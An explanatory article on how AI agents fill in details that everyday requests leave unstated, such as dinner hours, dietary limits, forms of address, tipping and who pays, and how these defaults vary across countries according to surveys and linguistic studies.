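# Cultural differences in the unstated details of everyday requests, and how AI agents fill them in

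## What is a task default, and why does an everyday request depend on one?

Most everyday requests are underspecified, meaning they omit a detail that somebody must settle before acting. "Book dinner for four on Friday and send the guests an invitation" gives the meal, the day and the headcount, though four may or may not include the person asking. It leaves out the time, the cuisine, any dietary limits, the price and who pays, as well as the invitation's tone, form of address and language. A friend who takes on the job has to settle each of these details, and so does an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that, besides answering questions, uses tools to take actions such as booking a table or sending a message.

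A task default is the value that a person or agent fills in for an omitted detail when nothing indicates otherwise. Two sensible people can have very different defaults. The table shows what two invented senders of the dinner request each expect but don't say.

| Omitted detail | Inés expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 9:30 p.m. | 6:30 p.m., because two guests have small children |
| Cuisine | Dishes for the whole table to share | A plate for each person |
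| Dietary limits | No pork | No nuts, because of one guest's allergy |
| Price | Whatever a good place costs | Under $30 a head |
| Who pays | Inés, because she did the inviting | Everyone, for what they ordered |
| Tone | Warm and chatty | Two lines with the time and address |
| Form of address | Title and surname for the oldest guest | First names |
| Language | Spanish | English |

Both sent the same twelve-word request. If an agent books Inés a table for 6:30, it doesn't violate her instructions, but she will still think it did the job badly.

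The word "default" has meant roughly this in AI for half a century. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed that a mind or a machine makes sense of a situation by recalling a "frame", a remembered outline with slots to fill. Most slots already contain a default value, which is easily replaced when better information arrives. His example was a child's birthday party, with defaults he labelled typically American: Sunday best, hide and seek, cake, hot dogs, and ice cream in the standard three flavours. He left the slot for the present empty, and argued that the gap forces a guest to think about what to bring. An empty slot like this prompts an agent to ask the user a clarifying question, but a slot that already holds a plausible value does not, even when the value is wrong for that user.

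A language model's defaults come from the text it learned from, not from a list someone wrote. A base model only continues text, but developers train an instruction-tuned model further to follow requests, and its defaults also come from that extra training. The model's prior is what it assumes about the user or the answer before it has seen any cue. A cue is anything that hints at the user's background, such as a shop name, the format of a phone number or the language of the message. If a model assumes that any message in English comes from an American, that assumption is its prior, and the 7 p.m. table and the price in dollars are the task defaults that follow from it. Per-user adaptation is when the agent changes those defaults for one user based on cues, a profile or stored memory.

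### Why people leave the details out

The usual explanation starts with the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation is a cooperative effort in which people expect one another to follow certain maxims. His maxim of quantity is to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about the second part, because saying too much might merely waste time, but he answered that hearers look for a point in surplus information and can be misled. If the request had read "Book dinner for four on Friday, in a restaurant that is open, at an hour when people eat dinner," the listener would wonder whether an earlier booking had gone wrong. A cooperative speaker therefore leaves out the obvious, and an agent should expect even careful users to do so. Grice also applied the maxim to actions. If he is mending a car and needs four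 screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six", which the helper can do only by knowing the job.

What counts as obvious depends on common ground, the information that people in a conversation presume they share. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to Grice's lectures. Information that each person knows is not common ground unless they also presume that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with Betty, who emails Fred and Barney that she will be in town. Both men know her plans whether she writes to them jointly or separately, but only a joint email lets each count on the other knowing. In *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) gives two sources for such presumptions. Personal common ground comes from what two people have done together.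 Communal common ground comes from finding out that the other person belongs to some community, such as New Zealanders, eye doctors or teenagers, and assuming they know what its members know. Clark's examples include the expected course of a restaurant visit, which he thinks may be very different in America and in Korea.

A language model was trained on a great deal of text about restaurants in both countries, so it may well have the information that a Korean user is relying on. But it has nothing like Betty's joint email to establish which community the user belongs to, and the user writes as if to a neighbour.

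People also tend to overestimate how much they have in common with others, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Clark describes experiments by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which Columbia University students looked at pictures of public figures and guessed how many of their fellow students could name each one. Their guesses were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.95 with actual recognition. Yet about half the students could name General Alexander Haig, and they thought him much easier to identify than the other half did. This was close to a best case, because the students were judging others at their own university. Someone typing a request to software has much less basis for judging what is shared.

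### Four kinds of omitted detail

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found underspecified queries throughout the standard benchmarks. It sorts the missing context into preferences about the response (its length, format or tone) and attributes of the user (expertise, location, age group or cultural background). These categories work well for a system that writes answers, but an agent booking a table also needs to know, for each missing detail, whether a right answer exists and who could supply it.

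Some details depend on the place. A locale is a place with its own standard conventions, such as currency, units, date format and emergency number. If the invitation gives the date as 4/12, each locale has one correct reading, which the agent can look up without asking anyone. But the agent can easily choose the wrong locale when a user who lives in London books a dinner in Zurich. The restaurant will charge in francs, while the user's idea of "not too expensive" is in pounds.

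The usual dinner hour is a statistical pattern. An agent can learn from a survey or a booking platform when people in a town sit down to eat, but not when this user does. If 40% of the town dines at eight and the rest scatter between six and ten, eight o'clock is the best single guess, but it is wrong for most people. Only the user can give the right answer for this Friday, although being half an hour off will often do no harm, unlike choosing the wrong currency.

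Social rules govern how to address a superior and, in many circles, who pays the bill. Members of the group notice when someone breaks these rules, so some answers are definitely wrong, and often one is right. Anyone from the community can explain the rules, but only the user knows that one guest is the head of the department, or that the two of them have been on first-name terms for ten years. Averages don't help either, because in a language with a formal and a familiar word for "you", an invitation has to use one of them.

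Some missing details depend on the individual user, such as a dislike of coriander, and data about the user's country reveal very little about them. The agent can learn these details through elicitation, which means asking for preferences, either during the task or in advance, or it can find a record of an earlier occasion. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, builds its tasks around "hidden intents", which are wishes the request leaves out but the agent could recover from past sessions, files in its workspace or a well-aimed question. A simulated user, played by a language model, keeps track of each one. Some hidden intents last for a single session and others persist. A dislike of coriander persists, but "I'm paying this time" applies to one evening, and an agent that stored it as a standing preference would wrongly assume that the user was paying for the next dinner too.

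The dinner request is also complicated because up to four people may have something they won't eat, and the host may not know about all of these restrictions. Even a well-timed question to the user would miss an allergy the user doesn't know about. The agent would have to ask the guests, most naturally in the invitation.

A single gap can also belong to more than one kind. "No pork" may be a religious rule for one guest and a dislike for another. The agent books the same restaurant for both, but it should be much more careful about offering the first guest a dish that contains a little bacon.

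### What changes when the system acts

If a chatbot suggests dinner at 7 p.m. on Friday and the user thinks that is far too early, the user can correct it before anything is booked. An agent enters the same guess in a booking form that accepts only one time, so it can't hedge or offer a range. Unless the agent reports what it entered, the user may first learn the time from the restaurant.

*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes several responses to missing information. The agent may ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on and flag what it assumed, carry on as though the assumption were fact, or drop the part of the task that depended on the missing information. A detail the agent fills in is a stated assumption if it tells the user and a silent assumption if it doesn't. In a written answer, stating the assumption is largely a courtesy, because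 the user can often spot the guess anyway. When the agent takes an action, the user can object beforehand only if the agent states the assumption first. "I've invited everyone for 6:30, let me know if that's wrong" is a stated assumption that comes too late, because the invitations have already gone out.

How late depends on the action. The host can usually cancel a restaurant booking, but can't unsend an invitation that three people have read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify about a million tool calls from its own traffic, each a single step in which an agent uses a tool. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These numbers are reassuring, but nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is routine.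 The second half of the dinner request contains one irreversible action.

That half affects third parties most. The guests never saw the request and had no say in the defaults. If the oldest guest finds the invitation too familiar, she will attribute that to Inés, because she has no reason to suspect that software was involved. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) test whether agents respect requirements that users never state, including in cases like this. One request is to forward a project email thread to a new vendor, but the thread contains internal remarks on pricing that the sender would obviously want removed. They ran 16 models through 205 such scenarios and used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The best model met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

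That figure needs some care because the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, dates from December 2025 and the scenarios are deliberately hard. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. They also discarded any scenario whose hidden requirement the reviewers did not unanimously accept as a shared expectation. This is sensible for a fair test, but it keeps requirements everybody would want, such as not leaking prices to a vendor, and tends to filter out those on which Inés and Tom differ, so an agent could score 100% and still book Inés's table for 6:30.

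### What "culture" means here, and why studies use the country

Researchers who study culture in language models seldom define the term. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined it. According to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), when the field does have a working definition, it is usually the artifacts and practices that a social group shares. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) write in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* that anthropologists instead treat culture as something people enact and dispute in particular situations, and distrust any list of fixed traits.

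Clark's definition of a cultural community is the most useful one for filling in requests. He defines it as a set of people with a shared expertise, made up of facts, norms and procedures that each member can assume the others know. Culture in this sense is what members can leave out when talking to each other. The definition covers regions, religions, professions and age groups as well as nations. Everyone belongs to several such communities, and many are nested, as San Franciscans are within Californians.

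Hardly anyone can measure all that, so studies use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The most popular is country, mostly for practical reasons. Surveys make it easy to compare whole populations, and AlKhamissi and colleagues think this explains why survey-based notions of culture stay attractive despite the nuance they lose. *Cultural Authenticity* favours a more fluid idea of culture, but its data come from a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. Language is the main rival proxy, because every message is in some language, whereas users often supply no other background. But *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Some studies use a much coarser grouping and test whether a model leans towards WEIRD (Western, educated,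 industrialised, rich and democratic) populations, which much research and text over-represents.

Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, a survey of over 375 papers, accept that such proxies are useful but warn that they can hide the variety within a group. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating them as partial windows. How much a proxy reveals depends on the kind of detail. The country is usually the right unit for the currency and the emergency number, because governments set those. It is a less reliable guide to when people eat dinner or whether they like coriander, which governments don't decide.

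## How do defaults for food, scheduling, politeness and money differ between countries?

Most of the evidence compares countries, though country may be a crude stand-in for culture. Countries differ widely on some details of the dinner request, but the quality of the evidence varies by topic. The data on when Norwegians and Spaniards eat is solid but ageing. It comes from statistical offices, which asked tens of thousands of Europeans to record what they were doing in every ten-minute slot of a day. Research on manners relies on questionnaires that students filled in decades ago. There is plenty of etiquette advice about who should pay for dinner, but much less data on who actually pays.

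### When the morning ends and the evening begins

The request "Message everyone in the morning and book us something for the evening" gives no clock times, so an agent has to convert "morning" and "evening" into hours before acting. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018), in *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*, studied when people in different countries use such words. They translated "good morning", "good afternoon", "good evening", "good night" and, for comparison, "hello" into 53 languages and variants, then collected tweets containing them between September and December 2016. About 10.5 million tweets had a usable country and local time. Of 1,000 American "good morning" tweets they checked, 97.9% were real greetings.

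The average time for "good morning" was 8:33 a.m. in the United States, 9:07 in Britain and 9:43 in Spain. "Good afternoon" varied more, from 1:26 p.m. in the United States to 2:31 in Britain and 4:44 in Spain. For Spain, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez compared the two greetings in ten-minute steps to find when people switch. "Buenos días" is clearly more common until 2 p.m. and "buenas tardes" from 2:40, while neither is clearly more common in between. They connect the late switch with lunch, the main meal of the Spanish day, which normally falls between 1 and 3 p.m. People then use "buenas tardes" until 9 p.m., because Spanish has a single word, *tarde*, for afternoon and evening. Americans switch from "good afternoon" to "good evening" at around 4:30.

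Suppose one of Inés's guests replies that she is busy on Friday *por la tarde*. An agent that translates this as "in the afternoon" will treat her as free at 7 p.m., though she may be busy until nine. And if Inés tells the agent to send something "tomorrow morning", it may treat the deadline as missed at 12:30, although in Spain the morning still has more than an hour left.

The time of day a greeting names is only a rough guide to when people use it. British people sent "good night" at 7:49 p.m. on average, but time-use diaries put British bedtime at about 11 p.m. The French say "bonjour" all day, so their average "good morning" was sent at 12:37 p.m. Timing also differs within a country. In the United States, people sent "buenos días" 24 minutes earlier on average than "good morning".

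Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, asked crowdworkers in the United States (100), India (100), Brazil (91) and Italy (58) when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night start and end. They largely agreed about morning and noon, but less about afternoon and evening. On average, night began at 6:59 p.m. for the Americans, 6:22 for the Italians, 4:49 for the Indians and 3:16 for the Brazilians. Many Brazilian workers explained that Portuguese uses *noite* for both evening and night, and that darkness falls quickly in their climate. But it is still light at 3:16, so a few stray answers may also have pulled the average earlier, which can easily happen in a sample of 91. The Indian figures are hard to interpret for a different reason, because only 16 of the 100 workers were native Hindi speakers and the rest spoke a mixture of other languages. Shwartz ran the survey in October, and some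 workers said their answers would change with the season.

Shwartz also tested whether software could work out these hours from text. One method searched Wikipedia for clock times near words such as "evening". Its labels matched the crowdworkers' for between 65% (Portuguese) and 90% (Italian) of the minutes in a day. Two other methods used multilingual BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words. They scored from 49% to 96%, depending on the language and how she set up the blanks. In Finnish, the Wikipedia method produced a night 20 hours long, because 82% of the time words it found meant "night". Shwartz blames part of the trouble on reporting bias, meaning that people seldom write down what everyone already knows. These results are old and BERT is many generations out of date, but people still seldom write down facts such as what time evening starts.

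The length of an event can differ between countries, as can the time of day it happens. Shwartz mentions a survey of crowdworkers by Acharya and colleagues (2021), in which a wedding lasted a few hours in the United States and a few days in India. An agent that blocks out only Saturday afternoon for "my cousin's wedding" might need to block out several days if the wedding is in India.

A request for dinner on Friday carries different assumptions in different countries. In most of Europe and the Americas, Friday dinner comes at the start of the weekend. In Egypt and Saudi Arabia the weekend is Friday and Saturday, so the guests have had the day off and go back to work on Sunday. In Israel the Sabbath begins at sunset on Friday and many restaurants close, so an agent in Jerusalem may have trouble finding a table. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez found evidence of the working week in tweets, since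 people in many countries said "good morning" later on Saturdays and Sundays. The delay was smaller in India, which they took as a sign that many Indians don't get the weekend off.

### Whether 8 p.m. means 8 p.m.

A booking also assumes that the guests turn up roughly on time. Van Eerde and Azar (2020), in *Too Late?*, surveyed 76 South African, 86 Dutch and 83 Pakistani respondents about lateness. They distinguish clock-time cultures, where people go by the hour, from event-time cultures, where people move on when they finish what they are doing. The Pakistani respondents, whom they place in an event-time culture, defined lateness for business meetings differently from the others and accepted longer delays for appointments. With fewer than a hundred respondents per country, the survey is weak evidence of national norms, and its findings on business meetings may not apply to dinner with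 friends.

The best-known comparison of how countries treat time is *The Pace of Life in 31 Countries* (Levine and Norenzayan, 1999). Between 1992 and 1995, helpers timed pedestrians over 60 feet, timed how long postal clerks took to sell a stamp, and checked bank clocks against the telephone company's time. In most countries they visited only one large city. Switzerland was fastest overall and Mexico slowest. Postal clerks took 13 seconds in Germany, 37 in the United States and 70 in Mexico. Bank clocks were off by an average of 19 seconds in Switzerland, 68 in the United States and 210 in El Salvador.

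These numbers are weak evidence of national attitudes to punctuality. The measures are only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.25 between walking speed and clock accuracy. The overall pace correlated at 0.74 with national income per head, so it may reflect wealth as much as attitudes. Italy had the second most accurate clocks, though few people would name it as a punctual country. Nobody measured when people arrived for dinner. An agent that used this study to tell the Mexican guests to come half an hour early would be insulting them on the basis of evidence such as slow post office service in the 1990s. It would do better to find out how long the restaurant holds a table and put that in the invitation.

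### Meal hours

The evidence on meal times is much better. *Latitudinal trends in human primary activities* (Martín-Olalla, 2017) analysed time-use surveys from 17 European countries, the United States and Canada, in which people kept a diary of their day. It defined the time of each meal as the moment when the largest share of people were eating. The table gives some of the results, with European figures for adults aged 20 to 74 and American figures for employed people on weekdays.

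| Country | Work ends | Lunch | Dinner | Bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4:00 p.m. | 11:40 a.m. | 4:40 p.m. | 11:20 p.m. |
| Finland | 4:20 p.m. | 11:40 a.m. | 5:10 p.m. | 10:50 p.m. |
| United Kingdom | 5:10 p.m. | 1:00 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | 11:00 p.m. |
| United States | 4:55 p.m. | 12:15 p.m. | 6:40 p.m. | 10:25 p.m. |
| Germany | 4:40 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 6:50 p.m. | 10:50 p.m. |
| Poland | 5:00 p.m. | 2:00 p.m. | 7:10 p.m. | 10:10 p.m. |
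| France | 6:00 p.m. | 12:40 p.m. | 7:50 p.m. | 10:50 p.m. |
| Italy | 6:00 p.m. | 1:10 p.m. | 8:20 p.m. | 11:00 p.m. |
| Spain | 7:10 p.m. | 2:30 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. | 11:50 p.m. |

Dinner time varies by nearly five hours, while bedtime varies by less than two across all 19 countries. A Norwegian who eats at 4:40 has more than six hours left before bed, and a Spaniard has a little over two after dinner. "Let's do something after dinner on Friday" can therefore mean a film in Oslo, but in Madrid it means staying up late. For Inés, the 6:30 table that suits Tom would be 40 minutes before the typical Spanish working day ends.

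Part of the difference in mealtimes comes from how countries set their clocks. Spanish clocks run about 70 minutes ahead of the sun and American clocks about ten. In solar time, employed Spaniards eat dinner at 8:15 p.m. and employed Americans at 6:30, a gap of one and three quarter hours, compared with two and three quarters by the clock. Martín-Olalla argues that Europeans dine about three hours after the time of the midwinter sunset all year round. Measured from that time, dinner varies about 40% less between European countries, excluding Norway. *The winter day as an constraint for human activity in Western Europe* (Martín-Olalla, 2018), a related paper on six countries, suggests that the Spanish moved lunch later by the clock when their clocks went forward an hour in 1940, while the French kept eating at the same clock time.

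Daylight doesn't determine these hours, even if it helps explain how they came about. The United States lies at about the same latitude as Spain, yet working Americans eat dinner less than two hours after the midwinter sunset time and working Spaniards more than three and a half hours after it. A booking form takes only a clock time, so the agent needs to know the local habit but not the reason for it.

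The main weakness of these data is their age. The European figures come from surveys before 2005, many of them from the last decades of the twentieth century. All 19 countries are Western, so the data can't help an agent booking in Seoul or Lagos. The diaries also don't separate snacks from proper meals, and they describe ordinary days rather than social occasions. Norwegians who eat with their families at 4:40 presumably don't meet friends at a restaurant then, so an agent that used this figure to book dinner for four friends would probably choose the wrong time.

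A national average also predicts individual habits better in some countries than in others. *Homogenization of eating times in the United Kingdom and Spain* compares people aged 16 to 65 in the two countries. Spaniards concentrate lunch between 1:30 and 4 p.m. and dinner between 8:30 and 11 p.m., with sharp peaks at about 2:20 and 9:10. Britons spread their meals through the day and never reach comparable peaks. An agent that uses the national average as its default will therefore guess dinner time reasonably well for a Spaniard but poorly for a Briton.

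### What counts as a meal, and who can eat it

If a Spanish user asks for a table for "the big family meal on Sunday", 2:30 p.m. is a sensible booking, but an American might well mean the evening. In a YouGov survey of Americans, 86% said they always or usually eat dinner, compared with 59% for lunch and 56% for breakfast. Half called dinner their favourite meal.

Countries also differ in how many households eat dinner together. YouGov's *Across the West, most people are now watching video content* surveyed more than 13,000 adults in 12 Western countries. Of the Americans who live with someone else, 27% eat in a different room or at a different time, compared with 21% in Britain and about a tenth in Denmark. An agent that keeps a shared dinner hour free on everyone's calendar would suit most Danish households but inconvenience some American ones.

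Countries differ in how important people consider breakfast and in what they eat for it. In a YouGov poll, 74% of respondents in Hong Kong and 72% in China agreed that breakfast is important, compared with 47% in Britain and Germany and 46% in Denmark. The poll is weak evidence about whether a hotel booking should include breakfast, because it asked for opinions rather than eating habits, and many of the Europeans who didn't agree were neutral. Shwartz notes that in ConceptNet, a multilingual database of everyday knowledge, the English entry for breakfast lists pancakes, while the Chinese entry mentions noodles.

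For the Friday dinner, the most serious mistakes concern what the guests can't eat. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020, 39% described themselves as vegetarian. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans did. If four people are drawn at random from the population, the chance that at least one is vegetarian is 1 − 0.61⁴, or about 86%, in India, and 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, in the United States. A steakhouse is therefore a risky default in Delhi, and even in the United States it would be wrong for roughly one table in seven. These are rough estimates, since friends are not a random draw and people often eat with others of the same religion or family.

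Vegetarianism also varies widely by religion within India. In Pew's survey, 92% of Jains were vegetarian, but only 8% of Muslims were. Religion predicts other food restrictions as well. Observant Muslims avoid pork and alcohol, many Hindus avoid beef, and Jews who keep kosher don't mix meat and dairy. An agent that knows a country's religious make-up can roughly estimate how likely a guest is to follow each of these rules, but not how strictly a particular guest observes them.

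Religion can affect when people eat as well as what they eat. During Ramadan, observant Muslims eat nothing between dawn and sunset. Ramadan starts about eleven days earlier each year, so over the decades sunset on a fasting day in London can fall before 4 p.m. or after 9. Tom's 6:30 table would suit a fasting guest during a winter Ramadan, but during a summer one the guest wouldn't be able to eat until after the dinner was over.

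### How many is "some"?

In *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers*, Stateva, Stepanov and colleagues (2019) tested whether quantity words cover the same amounts in English, French, German and Slovenian. Their 108 participants, most of them students, read 50 short descriptions, each giving a total of between 100 and 200 and the size of a part of it, which ranged from 1% to 99% of the total. They rated on a five-point scale how well sentences with "few", "some", "half", "most" and "almost all" fitted each description.

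"Half", "most" and "almost all" meant much the same in every language. "Few" was similar in the three languages that included it, fitting best below 25%, though the French version used *un peu*, closer to "a little", so that result deserves some caution. The exception was "some", which English speakers accepted for anything from 3% to about 80% of the total, while speakers of the other languages accepted their equivalent only up to slightly less than half.

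A second experiment, with 29 French-speaking and 34 English-speaking students, tested whether people take "some" to rule out "all". Participants read that a character had some of the objects, then chose between a picture of the character with two of the six objects and a picture with all six. The French speakers picked the two-object picture 92% of the time, and the English speakers 57%. When the sentence said "only some", both groups picked the two-object picture more than 90% of the time, so the English speakers understood the task.

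Suppose the host adds, "some of the guests don't drink". An English speaker could mean three of the four, or conceivably everyone. A French speaker who writes *quelques* more likely means a minority. If an agent translates the word and then chooses a wine bar because most people will be drinking, it has mistakenly treated a vague remark as a precise one. The study used groups of over a hundred, and its findings may not apply to a table of four, since earlier research found that the size of the group changes what "few" means. With so few guests, the agent can ask how many don't drink.

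### Asking and addressing

One question of manners is how directly to word the invitation. In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka and colleagues studied directness in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting or apologising. Participants, mainly university students, filled in the missing line in short written dialogues. In one, a student wants a roommate to clean up the kitchen. The researchers placed each answer on a scale of directness, from orders such as "Clean up the kitchen", through conventional questions such as "Could you clean up the kitchen?", to hints such as "The kitchen's in a bit of a mess".

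In a 1989 comparison of five groups of students, Blum-Kulka and Juliane House found that every group used the conventional question most, but that the groups differed in how often they were direct. Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers. Canadian French and German speakers were in the middle, and Australian English speakers were the least direct. The same students also varied their directness depending on whom they were asking and for what.

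The shared preference for conventional questions gives an agent a fairly safe default, such as "Could you come to dinner on Friday?", which would offend almost nobody. Adding padding is riskier. "I was wondering whether you might possibly be free" may suit an Australian host, but a close friend in Buenos Aires could find it oddly stiff and wonder what has gone wrong. The findings are nearly forty years old and record what students wrote they would say, which may be tidier than what they actually say.

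The rules for choosing between a familiar and a formal "you" differ too. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Roger Brown and Albert Gilman argued that Europeans had once chosen mainly by rank. A master used the familiar form with a servant, who answered with the formal one. By the twentieth century closeness had become more important, so two people normally used the same form with each other. Brown and Gilman also gave a questionnaire to foreign visitors in Boston, mostly students. When choosing the familiar form, the Germans gave more weight to family ties and the French to comradeship. The sample was small and is over sixty years old.

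Rules about formal address can change quickly. Swedes largely gave it up within a few years around 1970, so an agent that learned Swedish manners from older books would sound old-fashioned. The rules also vary within one language. In Madrid, *usted* mainly signals respect or distance, but in parts of Colombia people use it with close friends and family. Inés's oldest guest may expect *usted*, but the agent can't tell from the word "Spanish" alone what it will convey.

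In Japanese and Korean the choice extends to the verbs. Speakers change verb endings according to how formal they are being with the listener, and often choose different words to show respect for the person they are talking about. How much respect to show that person can also depend on who is listening. A Japanese employee normally uses a title or the respectful suffix *-san* for the head of the department, but drops it when writing to a client, because showing respect to one's own side in front of an outsider is impolite. If the Friday guests are clients and the invitation mentions that the boss is coming, an agent that adds *-san* to every name will wrongly add it to the boss's.

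### When "no" may mean "ask again"

Persian speakers practise *taarof*, a form of courtesy in which people may make offers they don't expect others to accept and turn down things they want. This can be a problem for an agent, because the literal meaning of a message may be the opposite of what the sender wants.

Suppose the agent invites Maryam, an Iranian friend of Inés, to the Friday dinner. Maryam replies that it is very kind, but she wouldn't want to put anyone to any trouble. The agent takes this literally as a refusal and cuts the booking to three. An Iranian host would more likely write back that it is no trouble and that the evening wouldn't be the same without her. Maryam might decline once more, the host would insist again, and she would accept. She declines at first to show that she doesn't take the invitation for granted, and the host insists to show that it is sincere. An agent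 that stops after her first reply leaves Maryam believing that Inés never really wanted her there.

But the agent can't treat every "no" as a "yes". Maryam may have other plans, and then repeated messages become a nuisance. A specific reason, such as a flight on Friday afternoon, usually suggests a real refusal, while a general worry about causing trouble suggests she might accept if asked again. How long this exchange goes on depends on how well people know each other, and close friends may skip it. The agent should probably ask once more, or show Inés the reply and let her judge, because another warm message is little trouble and crossing Maryam off may hurt her.

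The same courtesy applies to money. An Iranian taxi driver or shopkeeper may wave away payment with a phrase meaning roughly that it is not worthy of the customer. The driver still expects the fare, so the customer should insist on paying. Maryam's offer at the end of the meal to pay for everyone may be a ritual too. An agent that takes her at her word and sends her the bill makes a much worse mistake than the one about the booking.

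### What "under $30 a head" buys

How much food a price limit buys depends on what menu prices include. American menus normally leave out sales tax and the tip. With 8% tax and an 18% tip on the menu price, Tom's $30 covers about $23.80 of food and drink. In France the menu price includes tax and service, so €30 buys €30 worth of food, and any tip is a small extra. In Japan customers don't usually tip, and staff may try to return any tip they are given.

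An agent that compares menu prices with Tom's limit in an American city will therefore go over budget without noticing. One that applies American habits in Tokyo will set aside money for a tip that nobody expects. Even within the United States, tipping varies more than guidebooks suggest. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of nearly 12,000 American adults, 57% said they would tip 15% or less for an average meal in a sit-down restaurant, and about a quarter said 20% or more. An agent that adds 20% automatically would tip more than most Americans say they would.

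Words like "reasonable" and "expensive" also mean different things in different countries. Shwartz mentions that crowdworkers in India and the United States gave different answers when Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked them whether a price was high. Differences in income and in the item's local price presumably explain some of this. If Inés asks for "a good place that isn't too expensive", the agent has to guess a number, and converting a typical American figure into euros would produce a precise answer with no real basis.

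### Who pays, and what to give

Accounts of how people split the bill usually describe conventions without figures for how many people follow them. In China, the person who invited the others traditionally pays for the table, though the guests may compete for the bill before giving in. German servers routinely ask whether a group is paying together or separately. In Germany, the person whose birthday it is often treats the others, while in the United States friends often cover that person's share. All these customs have exceptions. For example, colleagues of the same rank in Shanghai may well split a lunch bill on their phones.

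The rule for dividing a restaurant bill also affects what people order. Uri Gneezy, Ernan Haruvy and Hadas Yafe (2004) found in an experiment at an Israeli restaurant that diners ordered more when they split the bill evenly than when each person paid for their own meal. If Tom's guests expect to pay for what they ordered and the agent writes "we'll split the bill", a guest who has only a salad will pay for part of someone else's steak. If Inés's guests get the same message, they will think she invited them to dinner and then charged them for it. It is safer for the agent to leave payment out of the invitation, unless the restaurant requires a deposit, in which case the agent must choose whose card to use.

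Cash gifts follow strict rules, which can be opposite in neighbouring countries. Chinese wedding guests usually give money in a red envelope, prefer even sums and avoid the number four, which sounds like the word for death. Japanese guests traditionally give an odd number of 10,000-yen notes, commonly three from a friend, because an even number can be split equally, which suggests that the couple will separate. An agent that has learned "even numbers are lucky at Asian weddings" could send a Japanese couple 40,000 yen, which is an even number of notes and includes a four, also unlucky in Japan.

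## How well do country, region and age predict what one person expects?

A national average helps an agent only to the extent that the user resembles other people in their country. In an invented example, 70% of users in country A want dinner before 7:30 p.m., but only 20% in country B do. An agent has equal numbers of users in the two countries and must choose an early or a late table for each of them. Overall, 45% want an early table, so an agent with one default for everyone should book late and will be right 55% of the time. An agent that knows each user's country books early in A and late in B. It is right for 70% of users in A and 80% in B, or 75% overall, so one user in four still gets the wrong table.

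Only users in country A benefit, and the share of them who get the table they want rises from 30% to 70%. Nothing changes for users in B, because the single default already suited most of them. The gain also depends on the agent getting the country right. If it assigns one in ten users from each country to the other, its accuracy drops from 75% to 70%. If it gets four in ten wrong, it does no better than with a single default.

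### How much of the variation lies between countries

Researchers measure this with variance, the average squared distance between each person's answer and the overall mean. Variance is the sum of a between-country part, which reflects how far national means are from the overall mean, and a within-country part, which reflects how far people's answers are from their own national mean. The share of variance that country explains is the between-country part divided by the total.

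If early diners in the invented example count as 1 and late diners as 0, the overall mean is 0.45 and the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. Each national mean is 0.25 from the overall mean, so the between-country variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. Country explains about 25% of the total variance. Survey researchers would call that a large effect, but an agent that chose dinner times by country would still book the wrong time for a quarter of the users.

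For values, the real share is usually smaller. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores countries on values such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Country explained 16% to 21% of the variance, depending on the value. For acceptance of unequal power, seven broad occupational categories explained about half the variance. In the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), Taras said he could predict people's values fairly accurately from their income but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. The pooled data don't quite support that, because each data point was the average of a study's whole sample rather than one person's answer.

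Country explains even less of the variation between individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of Hofstede's work, cites estimates of 4.2% from Hofstede himself, roughly 2% to 4% from a later reanalysis of his data, and 1.2% from a review of research on individualism and collectivism. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three other datasets, the largest covering nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that distinguishes cultures.

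Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) take the other side in *On “Nationology”*, arguing that culture belongs to groups by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to measure. When they averaged people's answers by town or region, country accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings added very little.

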